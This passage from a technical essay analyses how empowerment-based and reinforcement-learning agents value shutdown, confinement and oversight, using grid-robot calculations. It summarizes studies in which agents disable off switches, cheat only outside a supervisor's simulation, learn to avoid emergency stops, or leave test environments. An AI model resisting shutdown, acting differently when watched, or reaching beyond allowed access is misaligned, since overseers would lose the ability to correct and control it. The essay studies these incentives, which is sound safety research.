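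Turner and colleagues preferred a different measure, which they call POWER. It measures how well the agent could do from a given state by acting optimally, averaged over a range of reward functions, with later rewards discounted. It counts rewards along the way, so it would include those from the seven moves before a scheduled shutdown. Unlike empowerment, POWER does not have to be zero after permanent shutdown. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward for staying there, while a state from which it can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3.

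## What counts as an action and what the agent predicts

In the earlier calculations, shutdown scores zero because the robot's commands no longer have any effect, but not every off switch works that way. Normally, the robot's program decides on a move and sends a command along a wire, the motors turn the wheels, the robot's position changes, and the sensor reports the new position. A switch can break this chain of causes at any link, but the break lowers the robot's empowerment only if it comes after the link that the designer treats as the action.

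### Where the switch acts

Empowerment does not depend on what the agent usually does, and Salge and colleagues define its channel by intervention. To find out what a command does, one sets it from outside and observes the result, ignoring what would normally have produced the command.

Suppose the grid robot's off switch cuts the wire between the program and the motors. Setting the command to "east" then doesn't turn the wheels, so the score is zero, as it was for the paralysed robot.

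Suppose instead that the switch halts the program and leaves the rest of the robot intact. No commands go out, so the robot stands just as still as before. But if a command for "east" arrived, the robot would roll east. Some sequence of commands would still take it to each of the 61 cells, so its empowerment is still 5.93 bits. A robot with a halted program is in effect the "empty shell" of Klyubin and colleagues' comparison.

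The table gives the robot's five-step score on the open floor for three choices of what counts as an action. As before, the robot's figures are hand calculations.

| State of the robot | Actions are the program's decisions (bits) | Actions are commands on the wire (bits) | Actions are wheel movements (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Program halted | 0 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
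| Wire to the motors cut | 0 | 0 | 5.93 |
| Position sensor dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a halted program sends no command, whatever decision one writes into its memory. In the last column, the score stays high even with the wire cut, because someone could still turn the wheels by hand. Cutting all the power also stops the sensor, so that case scores zero in every column.

These differences affect what the robot does. If actions are commands on the wire, a button that halts the program leads to a state that scores 5.93 bits, the same as waiting or moving on the open floor, so the robot's tie-breaking rule would decide whether it pressed the button. It would never press a button that cut the wire, although both buttons would appear to do the same thing to someone watching. A designer who wanted a robot to tolerate being switched off could therefore put the switch in the program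 and define actions as commands, but the robot might then keep halting itself.

### Scoring what the agent really does

Effective empowerment, which is calculated from the policy the agent actually follows, does reflect whether the program has been halted. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used such a measure to train a robot to help a person without working out what the person wants. The robot acts so that the person's actions have more influence on what happens later, for instance by moving an obstacle out of the way.

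For an agent in state s with policy π, the measure is

I(A;S⁺|s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s⁺|s,a) log₂ [ p(s⁺|s,a) / p(s⁺|s) ]

where A is the current action and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The probability p(s⁺|s) is the average over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes them. Nothing in the formula is maximized, so the measure applies to any agent, whatever it is trying to do.

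The next table compares the two measures for the robot on the open floor at a horizon of one step, with commands as actions.

| State of the robot | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and picks all five actions equally often | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Works, and always follows the same route | 2.32 | 0 |
| Program halted | 2.32 | 0 |
| Wire cut, program still picks all five equally often | 0 | 0 |

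An agent that maximized effective empowerment would avoid a switch that halts its program as well as one that cuts a wire. However, a working robot with a fixed routine also has zero effective empowerment, because someone who already knows the routine learns nothing about the robot's next position from seeing its command. An overseer who ordered the robot to follow one procedure exactly would therefore reduce its effective empowerment as much as one who halted its program.

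The greedy rule has the same effect. A greedy robot leaving the nine-cell room through an open door always makes the same move from a given cell, so its effective empowerment is zero all the way out, even as its empowerment rises. Effective empowerment is therefore zero for both a working greedy robot and a halted one, except where the working robot breaks ties at random.

Myers and colleagues also describe the measure geometrically. Each action leads to its own distribution over future states, and the policy's average of these distributions lies among them. They identify the mutual information with the distance from this average to the farthest distribution. That is correct if the agent chooses its actions in the proportions that attain channel capacity. For other policies, the mutual information is the average distance, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. For the person who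 leaves a lamp switch up nine times in ten, the distances are log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for "up" and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for "down". The mutual information is therefore 0.47 bits, far below the larger distance.

### Measurements on language-model agents

Myers and colleagues proved a link between their measure and success at tasks. A person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of the measure if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the world, every state is reachable and the horizon is long. Based on this result, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) hypothesized in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that effective empowerment could indicate how capable a language-model agent is, without anyone having to design and score tasks.

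Counting states does not work well for such agents, because the same state can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues instead trained neural networks on transcripts of the agents' activity. The networks learned to give high scores to observations that followed a given moment and low scores to observations from other transcripts. They scored observations once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action changed what came later.

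The method's estimates were checked against direct counts of states in two text-based games. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a grid of 25 cells containing boxes. When fixed boxes shut it in, it could only move between two cells and had very little effective empowerment. It had more when there was a way out, and more still when it was shut in by boxes it could move. In the other game, the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved disks between three rods. The estimates and the direct counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94.

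When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid of 16 cells and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The change of prompt did not alter the games or the permitted moves, so the channel capacity stayed the same, but the agents used less of it.

In the experiment closest to the question of shutdown and confinement, the agent had to log in before it could do its task. Song and colleagues modified a simulated website for shop administrators so that the agent started logged out and had to find a username and password on another page. Their standard instructions to the agent include that page's address. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never logged in during 182 runs, and neither did GPT-4o without memory in 20 runs.

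For the successful model, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information cannot be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative figure to their approximation. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, and only 22 of the 480 username entries were invalid.

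Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to detect agents that gain access to more than their designers intended. The scores pick out important moments, but they do not show whether the agent gained or lost options. An action's score is the distance from its distribution of later states to the agent's average distribution across its actions. Suppose the grid robot presses its own off button one time in ten and otherwise chooses evenly among its five usual actions. Over one step, pressing the button scores log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, and each of the other actions scores log₂(1/0.18) = 2.47 bits. The action that ends all the robot's options gets the highest score because the robot takes it least often and no other action leads to the same state.

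Two other results show that an agent can have a high empowerment estimate and still do poorly at its tasks. On a simulated copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs. This raised its estimated empowerment to about the level of GPT-4o-mini and o3, although it did poorly at the tasks. In a set of customer-service tasks that every model failed nearly always, smaller models had higher estimates because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. All these agents were pursuing assigned tasks, so the results concern how much influence they had and do not show that they sought it.

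### Fixed sequences and reactions

The robot's scores so far are open-loop, meaning the whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance. A closed-loop score can differ when something unpredictable happens that the agent could respond to.

Suppose an overseer tests whether the grid robot is paying attention. Just before its third move, a light turns red or green with equal odds. On red the robot must wait, and on green it must move, in whichever direction it chooses. Otherwise the overseer cuts its power for good and the final reading is "off". The light goes out before the final reading.

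Every fixed sequence either waits or moves at the third step, so each fails the test half the time. The robot's five-step score is therefore 0.5 × 5.93 = 2.97 bits by the erasure formula.

A robot that can react to the light never has to fail. On red it loses one move, which still leaves enough to reach any cell up to four moves away. On green it can reach the same cells, if necessary by stepping away and coming back. It can therefore be certain of ending in whichever of these 41 cells it chooses, and it can also choose to fail. This gives at least 42 outcomes, or 5.39 bits. (The cells five moves away could add a little more, because the robot can reach them when the light is green.)

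The difference changes how much risk the robot would take to avoid the test. If it could escape to open floor with no test, but might be permanently shut down on the way, the open-loop score would justify a shutdown risk of up to 50 per cent. The closed-loop score would justify a risk of up to about 9 per cent. A greedy robot using the open-loop score would therefore accept the higher risk to avoid a test that it would always pass. It would pass because it recomputes its scores at each step, and once the light is on, the light's colour is part of the current situation.

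Capdepuy worked out how to define closed-loop empowerment. Ordinary mutual information does not work when actions depend on the readings, because it counts things the agent only observed as things it influenced. Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely, and a robot raises a flag if it senses rain. If the weather stays the same until the next reading, the flag and that reading share 1 bit of information, although the robot has no influence on the weather.

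Capdepuy's solution uses directed information, a measure that the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. For two actions and the reading after the second, the quantity to maximize is

I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂|S₁,A₁)

The second term counts only what the second action adds once the first reading and first action are known. In the rain example, the first reading already shows that it is raining, so the flag adds nothing and the total is zero.

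Capdepuy notes that feedback cannot increase the capacity of a channel without memory, where each use is unaffected by earlier ones. It can increase the capacity of a channel with memory, and Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with an example in which feedback increases empowerment. The robot's world has memory, since the robot's position and the colour of the light carry over from one moment to the next. Even with memory, reacting to readings gains the robot nothing on the empty floor, because it can predict every reading on the way. Both versions give 5.93 bits there.

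Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop scoring to require much more computation but make little difference in most scenarios. That seems right for mazes and empty floors, but it is a less safe assumption for an agent under oversight, because overseers often give warnings and an open-loop score doesn't count the agent's ability to act on them.

### What a learned model leaves out

In most of the calculations so far, the robot has a correct forward model. A real agent usually has to learn its model, so Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own approximation of it, which is what the agent acts on.

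The simplest way for the robot to learn what its actions do is to count outcomes. If it has tried an action 20 times in one situation and ended in a particular cell 15 times, it predicts that cell with a probability of 75 per cent. For a button it has never pressed, this method gives zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose what the model predicts. If the model assumes that an untried button has no effect, the predicted score for pressing the permanent off button is 5.93 bits, the same as for waiting. If it predicts that the robot will land in a random nearby cell, the score is again 5.93 bits, because every cell on the open floor scores the same. The robot would have no reason to avoid the button in either case.

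A robot can't correct this mistake by experiencing permanent shutdown, because it never acts again afterward. It would have to learn from temporary shutdowns, from watching other robots or from information that its designer supplied. Temporary shutdowns can mislead it. Suppose someone has often switched the robot off for three steps and always switched it on again. With a ten-step horizon, its model would predict that being switched off reduces its empowerment by 0.97 bits. If the next shutdown were permanent, the actual reduction would be 7.79 bits, but the robot would try no harder to avoid it than to avoid a three-step shutdown.

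A learned model can also predict the agent's own movements accurately but leave out other people. Leu and colleagues built a physical robot to follow a co-worker, and it learned how its surroundings responded to its actions. Salge and Polani note that its model did not cover the person's behaviour, so its empowerment score would have left out a shutdown that depended on what the person did next.

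An agent's empowerment also falls when it is unsure of its current state, as it did for the agent lost on an infinite grid. Capdepuy gives the example of an agent in a row of three cells that can move left, move right or stay. At either end, it has 1 bit of empowerment if it knows which end it is at. If it knows only that it is equally likely to be at either end, it has 0.58 bits. It could get back to 1 bit by moving left until it was sure of being at the left end.

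Errors in the model count as noise only if the model represents them as uncertainty. Suppose the grid robot's wheels work perfectly, but its half-trained model gives each command an 80 per cent chance of the intended result and a 5 per cent chance of each of the other four. Its one-step score is then 1.20 bits instead of 2.32. Now suppose the model predicts one outcome for each command with certainty, but swaps north and south. The robot still scores the full 2.32 bits, because it predicts five different outcomes for its five actions. An agent can therefore give a dangerous place full value because its model makes confident but wrong predictions there.

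### Interventions as changed actions

When an overseer overrides an agent, what the agent learns depends on which action it records. If it records the action it chose, the override looks like a fact about the world, whereas if it records the action its body carried out, the world appears unchanged. Researchers have studied this choice in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to collect rewards.

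In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong described a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in if it is out in the rain. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, so that the agent appears to have decided to stop. They wanted the agent to keep learning as if nobody would interrupt it again.

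Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. It values each action as if the agent will take the best available actions afterwards. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks the property because it learns from the actions that actually follow, including those imposed on the agent. They also showed that a small change to Sarsa gives it the property.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any process that replaces an agent's chosen action with another. They trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random, which made its goal harder to reach.

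Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary algorithm avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt explain that each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them. An agent could behave well in both worlds if its designer recorded the supervisor's interventions as changed actions and the effects of the whisky as part of the world.

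In a third experiment, a supervisor simulated how the agent would behave and stopped it from acting in reality if it cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary algorithm learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Once trained, Q-learning tried to cheat in both, and the supervisor caught it every time. It earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour preferable because it made the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

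Neither paper examined empowerment maximizers, but their forward models involve the same choice. Suppose the overseer who forbids 30 of the 61 cells within the grid robot's reach enforces this by replacing any step into a forbidden cell with "wait". If the robot learns from the commands it chose, its model predicts that 31 cells are reachable, and it scores 4.95 bits. If it learns from the commands that reached its motors, "east" always moves it east in its training data. A model that generalized from the rest of the floor would then predict that all 61 cells are reachable, and the robot would score 5.93 bits.

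The same is true if the overseer stops the robot completely by replacing every command with "wait" from now on. The robot would score zero by the commands it chose and 5.93 bits by the commands it executed. If it were scored by executed commands, it would have no reason to disable the mechanism, but it would also have no reason to stay out of forbidden cells. Leaving shutdowns out of its model has the same drawback.

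A patch of glue on the floor that jammed the robot's motors for good would be the counterpart of the whisky. If the robot recorded only what its motors did, its score would not fall and it would drive straight in. To keep it away from the glue but indifferent to the overseer, the designer would have to record the command the robot chose when the glue jammed its motors, but the command the motors executed when the overseer substituted another. Langlois and Everitt point out that a change can be treated as part of the world only if it depends on what the agent would do in its current state. This rules out such re-labelling for the supervisor who simulated the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

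A robot that ignores interruptions also cannot prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that someone interrupts for an hour at two o'clock every night. Its designers would want it not to resist, but also to leave its work in a state where the interruption did little harm. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

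## Discounting the future

Standard n-step empowerment has no discount, so a designer who wants nearer outcomes to count for more has to change the calculation. The designer can add up empowerment over several horizons and give the longer ones less weight, reward the agent with its score at every step and discount later rewards, or score a single reading taken at a random future time. These methods assign different values to shutdown and confinement. The robot's figures are again hand calculations.

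### Weighting several horizons

At a very long horizon nearly every state can have the same score, so Schneider and colleagues proposed discounted empowerment, a weighted sum over many horizons:

D(s) = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), for k = 0, 1, …, H

The discount factor λ is above 0 and at most 1. One-step empowerment has a weight of 1, two-step empowerment λ, three-step empowerment λ², and so on. H is the length of an episode, which is one run of the agent before its world resets.

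Over horizons of one to five steps, the robot on the open floor scores 6.37 at λ = 0.5 and 19.45 at λ = 0.95. At the centre of the closed nine-cell room, it scores 5.29 and 13.49. Confinement therefore lowers the score by about 17 per cent at the lower λ and 31 per cent at the higher one. The loss is smaller at the lower λ because much of the weight falls on the one-step horizon, where the walls have no effect. Permanent shutdown makes every term zero, so it lowers the score by 100 per cent at either value.

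The table shows the share of the open-floor score that the robot loses in four conditions.

| Condition of the robot | λ = 0.5, horizons 1–5 | λ = 0.95, horizons 1–5 | λ = 0.95, horizons 1–10 | λ = 0.95, horizons 1–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed room, from the centre | 17% | 31% | 45% | 59% |
| Three-step pause starting now | 92% | 74% | 43% | 19% |
| Permanent shutdown at step 8, sensor blank | 0% | 0% | 34% | 76% |
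| Permanent shutdown now | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A shutdown at step 8 reduced the undiscounted ten-step score to zero, but the weighted sum over ten horizons keeps the terms for the seven readings before the shutdown. The robot therefore loses 34 per cent of the sum and still has a reason not to press its own off button early. The loss also grows gradually. With λ = 0.95 and horizons of one to five steps, the robot loses nothing until the shutdown is five steps away, when it loses 25 per cent. The loss then rises with each step to 48, 70, 88 and finally 100 per cent.

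The longest horizon in the sum still matters for interruptions and scheduled shutdowns, although Schneider and colleagues argue that their measure makes it unnecessary to find a horizon that suits the environment. With λ = 0.95, the robot would choose permanent shutdown at step 8 over a three-step pause now if the sum includes horizons up to 10, but it would choose the pause if the sum includes horizons up to 32. With λ = 0.5, it would choose the shutdown even with a longer sum, because the shutdown always reduces the sum by less than 2 per cent and the pause always reduces it by more than 87 per cent.

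A heavy discount also does little to stop the robot from preventing a shutdown if it gives up nothing else by doing so. For example, the robot on the open floor that can cancel its shutdown by reaching a cell six moves away heads straight for that cell at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.95. Its short-horizon terms are the same whichever way it steps, so its choice depends on the long-horizon terms, however small their weights. The discount would matter if the route led through a narrow corridor, where the robot would have to give up nearby options.

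Schneider and colleagues tested discounted empowerment as a way to prepare agents for later tasks. Their agents moved around a small grid world in episodes of 32 steps. At each step, an agent could move in one of four directions or wait. The agents first learned to maximize empowerment and then learned to reach a goal cell. For REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, the researchers repeated the second stage for every possible goal, in 835 runs.

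The prepared agents needed less experience to learn the goals than agents that started from scratch. The benefit shrank when the horizon was short or too long, while the discounted version did well without horizon tuning. Schneider and colleagues found the results sensitive to n but largely insensitive to λ, which they fixed at 0.95. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, preparation brought no clear improvement.

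That insensitivity concerns how fast agents learn to reach goals and may not extend to the risks they would take. Changing λ can change how much more an agent values one place than another without changing which it prefers. Over horizons of one to five steps, the robot would leave the closed room through the risky hatch if the chance of shutdown was below 17 per cent at λ = 0.5, or 31 per cent at λ = 0.95.

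### Empowerment as a reward

Instead of following the greedy rule, an agent can receive its empowerment as a reward at every step and plan to maximize the discounted total:

V = E(s₀) + γ E(s₁) + γ² E(s₂) + …

Here γ is the usual discount factor of reinforcement learning, at least 0 and below 1. It is separate from λ, and a designer can use both. Schneider and colleagues used λ = 0.95 inside the score and γ = 0.99 for the rewards.

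If the reward is a constant e per step, the discounted total is e/(1 − γ). A shutdown at step T removes the rewards from that step on, which add up to γᵀe/(1 − γ), so the robot loses a fraction γᵀ of the total. For a shutdown at step 20, the loss is 12 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 82 per cent at γ = 0.99.

These figures assume that the rewards stay constant until the shutdown. If each reward is the five-step score, and the robot's forward model predicts the shutdown and a blank sensor afterwards, the rewards stop five steps before the shutdown. The losses are then 21 and 86 per cent.

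A three-step pause that starts immediately reduces the robot's total by 6.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and by 0.7 per cent at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses less from a short interruption than an impatient one does, but more from a permanent shutdown in the future.

For a single gamble at the start, γ makes no difference. If the robot must decide now whether to stay in the room for good or risk the hatch, both totals contain the same factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the limit is still about 46 per cent, as under the greedy rule. Repeated risk is another matter. If the robot faces a 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown at every step, it is still running at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ, and a constant reward is worth

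e / (1 − 0.9γ)

The total with the risk is 47 per cent lower than the riskless total at γ = 0.9 and 91 per cent lower at γ = 0.99. Under the greedy rule, which counts only the next step, the reduction would be 10 per cent. An agent that adds up its empowerment over time therefore has a much stronger reason to escape an ongoing risk than one that compares next states.

Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019) worked out a reward of this kind in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the reward is log₂[p(a|s′,s)/π(a|s)], which measures how much easier it is to guess the action after seeing its result than before. The average of this reward is the effective empowerment of the agent's policy π. With γ = 0, the best achievable total is ordinary one-step empowerment. For larger γ, Leibfried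 and colleagues proved that the total can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions divided by 1 − γ. On the open floor, the robot reaches this limit if it picks its five actions equally often, which gives a total of 23.2 bits at γ = 0.9 and 232 bits at γ = 0.99.

If one-step rewards are added up over time, confinement also reduces the total, even without a longer horizon. A robot that actually uses all five actions soon leaves the centre of the closed room, and beside the walls some of its actions have the same result, which lowers its reward.

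Leibfried and colleagues computed the totals for a grid world with two rooms, a connecting door, a dead end and a goal. With empowerment as the only reward, the totals were high at the door and in the middle of each room, and low near walls, in corners and in the dead end. They were also low at the goal, because reaching it ended the episode. An agent with only this reward would therefore have had reason to avoid the goal.

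### A reading at a random time

Myers and colleagues apply the discount when choosing which later state to use in their measure of effective empowerment. That state comes a random number of steps, K, after the current action, and each step has probability 1 − γ of being the last. The average K is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The random-time measure differs from a weighted sum over horizons because the reading doesn't include the time K at which it was taken. Knowing K could only help to infer the action, so the random-time measure is never higher than the weighted average of the information at each separate time.

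How much a scheduled shutdown lowers the measure depends on how long an action's effects last. Suppose an agent switches a lamp on or off with equal probability and never touches it again. Every later reading reveals the choice, so the measure is 1 bit for any γ. If a permanent shutdown turns all readings from step 8 onward into "off for good", only readings before step 8 reveal the choice. The measure then falls to 0.52 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.07 bits at γ = 0.99.

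A shutdown can raise the measure when effects are brief. Suppose the robot has five buttons and a display that shows the last one it pressed, and it presses a button at random at every step. At γ = 0.9, there is a 10 per cent chance that the reading shows the current press. Otherwise it shows a later press, which looks the same, so the measure is only 0.03 bits. If the robot visibly shuts down at step 2, there are no later presses to mistake for the current one, and the measure rises to 0.23 bits.

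Myers and colleagues add up the measure over time, using γ a second time to discount later steps. Adding it up counts against shutdown because a switched-off agent has no influence in later steps, but shutdown can still score higher. In the button example, the discounted sum is 0.32 bits if the robot shuts down at step 3 and 0.26 if it runs forever. Myers and colleagues designed the measure for helping people, where this problem may never come up. A designer who gave the measure to a machine as its own objective could not assume that the machine would avoid being switched off.

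### Why the sign of the reward matters

Empowerment is never negative, so an agent rewarded for it tends to keep running if shutdown gives no reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency survival bias and the opposite tendency, which negative rewards cause, termination bias.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how strong the effect can be in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second program, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns rewards when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. In one common version of the method, these rewards are always positive.

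In the worked example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, an agent that steps back once and repeats the first move earns about 1.06, while one that copies the expert earns 0.77. An agent can therefore earn more imitation reward by delaying the end of the episode.

They also trained an agent without demonstrations, fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 so that every step earned the same positive reward. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, and reached about a third of the expert's performance. Staying upright is most of the task in Hopper, so the constant reward encouraged the right behavior. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, training with positive rewards and no special treatment of the episode's end failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

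Subtracting a constant from the score at each step can reverse the bias, as subtracting 6 bits did even on the open floor. With a smaller constant, the robot's preference depends on where it is. Suppose it receives its five-step score minus 4 bits for every step it runs, and nothing once it is off. On the open floor it gains 1.93 bits per step and keeps running. In the closed room, where it scores 3.17 bits, it loses 0.83 bits per step and would do better switched off. Running and being off are equally good at 16 distinguishable outcomes, since log₂ 16 = 4.

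The discount then determines how long a confinement the robot would accept. Suppose someone will move it permanently from the room to the open floor after a known number of steps, and it receives the closed-room score until then. It would wait up to 11 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 119 at γ = 0.99. If the wait were longer, it would shut itself down at once.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that gained by dying would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could make itself more dangerous. They note that a suicidal agent would be a risk too. Subtracting a constant from empowerment would make a poor tripwire, because the robot would shut down when it has few options and keep running when it has many.

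Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes none of these preferences, but some common forms of rescaling also subtract a constant, which can change them. Schneider and colleagues scaled their rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing every score by the highest one would do this and still give shutdown the lowest reward. Subtracting the lowest score among working states before dividing would give the worst working state a reward of zero, the same as being off.

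### How training records a shutdown

Subtracting a constant at each step changes the robot's preference only if the subtraction stops at shutdown. If the robot also lost 4 bits for every step it was off, being off would again be worse than being in the room. How the training software handles shutdown often determines which case applies, without the designer noticing.

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward r and the estimated value of the next state. *ReBound* (2026), which concerns driving, gives a standard form of this estimate in which a collision ends the episode. In simplified notation it is

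y = r + γ(1 − c) V(s′)

where c is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 if it did not. With c = 1, everything after the collision is worth nothing.

For the robot on the open floor, with a reward of 5.93 bits per step and γ = 0.99, an ordinary state has a value of 593 bits. If the software marks a shutdown as an ending, the last action before it has a value of 5.93 bits. If the software marks the shutdown as an ordinary interruption of training, and the next state looks like open floor, the same action has a value of 593 bits. The robot learns that being switched off reduces its future reward only in the first case, even though the machine and the switch are the same in both.

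A designer can also represent shutdown as an explicit absorbing state with its own reward, b, at every step. The state's total value is b/(1 − γ), so b = 0 gives the same result as ending the episode. Adding 4 bits of reward for every step the robot is off has the same effect on its choices as subtracting 4 bits for every step it runs. Kostrikov and colleagues used an explicit absorbing state to remove the bias from imitation learning. Their program learns the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations, so an agent can learn to end an episode when the expert would.

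In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguished time limits that belong to the task from those that only divide training into short runs. They argue that the agent needs to know how much time is left if the limit belongs to the task, but should still count the value of the state where the run stopped if the limit only divides training.

One experiment compared the options in a grid world with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as an ending but could not see the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach. An agent that could see the time stayed still when it could not reach a goal in time. An agent that treated the limit as an interruption headed for the larger goal from everywhere.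 In Hopper, an agent trained to treat the limit as an interruption learned from runs of only 200 steps to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

An agent that knows the deadline may also take actions whose penalties would come after it. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can jump into a trap for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, too late for the penalty. Hopper agents that were given the time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end. Similarly, a robot that is rewarded for empowerment and knows when it will be switched off could enter a place with many options now and no way out later, since it would be off before the loss of options reduced its reward.

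In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show how the choice affects an agent that an overseer can halt with an emergency stop. They took a partly trained policy for landing a simulated spacecraft and continued its training with no reward or penalty for being stopped. The policy should have stayed the same, but when the software marked each stop as an ending, the agent learned to avoid being stopped and its success at landing collapsed. They explain that an agent can't collect reward after an ending, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective.

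They treat the stop as an interruption and attach an explicit penalty of 1 to it, so the estimate is −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1. The designer then directly sets how much the agent loses by being stopped. If the robot's shutdown is instead marked as an ending, the robot loses γV(s′), which is 53 bits at γ = 0.9 and 587 bits at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 only to make the robot plan further ahead would therefore also make this loss eleven times as large.

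Reducing the loss an agent assigns to being stopped does not guarantee good behaviour. An existing method that trained the spacecraft only to avoid interventions led it to stay away from the ground, because the overseer had no reason to stop it at that distance. Pronovost and colleagues got it to land by also keeping it close to the original policy.

Another way to avoid survival bias is to reward changes in empowerment instead of its level. Reward shaping, a standard technique for speeding up learning, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state. If Φ is the robot's empowerment, nearly all the terms cancel when one adds them up:

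[γE(s₁) − E(s₀)] + γ[γE(s₂) − E(s₁)] + … = −E(s₀)

The total depends only on where the robot starts. With only this reward, the robot would be indifferent between running and shutdown, and between the room and the open floor. Adding it to the reward for a task could guide learning without changing which behaviour is best.

A constant added to Φ cancels in the same way, but it can still affect training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested such constants in two control tasks. In the task with a reward of 1 per step, shaping reliably sped up learning only when the constant was zero or negative. The choice of constant mattered more in the other task, where the reward was −1 per step.

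The cancellation also depends on how the software records the ending. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in episodic tasks only if absorbing states are treated appropriately. Empowerment meets this condition if the software gives the switched-off robot its true score of zero. If the software instead uses the robot's last working score of 5.93 bits as the final value, a shutdown at step T adds 5.93γᵀ to the total. This bonus is larger for earlier shutdowns, so the robot would learn to switch itself off as soon as it could.

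## When a loss of options is catastrophic

A loss can be catastrophic in at least four senses. It can be total, leaving the agent with nothing, or it can be irreversible. It can be disproportionate, meaning that it matters much more to the agent than other losses of similar size. It can also be beyond compensation, meaning that no gain, however large, would lead the agent to accept even a small risk of it. The table applies these tests to the grid robot at a horizon of five steps, again using figures calculated by hand.

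| Condition of the robot | Bits lost | Total | Irreversible | Disproportionate | Beyond compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown | 5.93 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the measure | No |
| Closed room of nine cells | 2.76 | No | Only if nobody ever opens it | No | No |
| Overseer who cuts the power in forbidden cells | 0.93 | No | No | No | No |

Permanent shutdown is a total loss of options because the score falls to zero, and it is irreversible because no action leads out of it. But irreversibility does not lower the score further, since a pause as long as the horizon also scores zero. A loss can also be total but temporary, as it was for the agent that did not know whether its overseer had reversed the lamp's controls.

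Whether shutdown is a disproportionate loss depends on how the loss is measured. Shutdown removes 60 of the robot's 61 outcomes and the closed room removes 52, a difference of about 15 per cent. In bits, the loss from shutdown is more than twice the loss from the room, because losing an outcome reduces the score more when fewer remain. Going from 61 outcomes to 60 removes 0.02 bits, while going from two to one removes a full bit. But every halving removes the same amount, so shutdown removes 5.93 bits for the 5.93 halvings between 61 outcomes and one, with no extra penalty for leaving only one. Confinement and oversight remove a smaller share of the score than of the outcomes. The overseer in the table, for example, removes 48 per cent of the outcomes but only 16 per cent of the score.

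### Risking shutdown for more options

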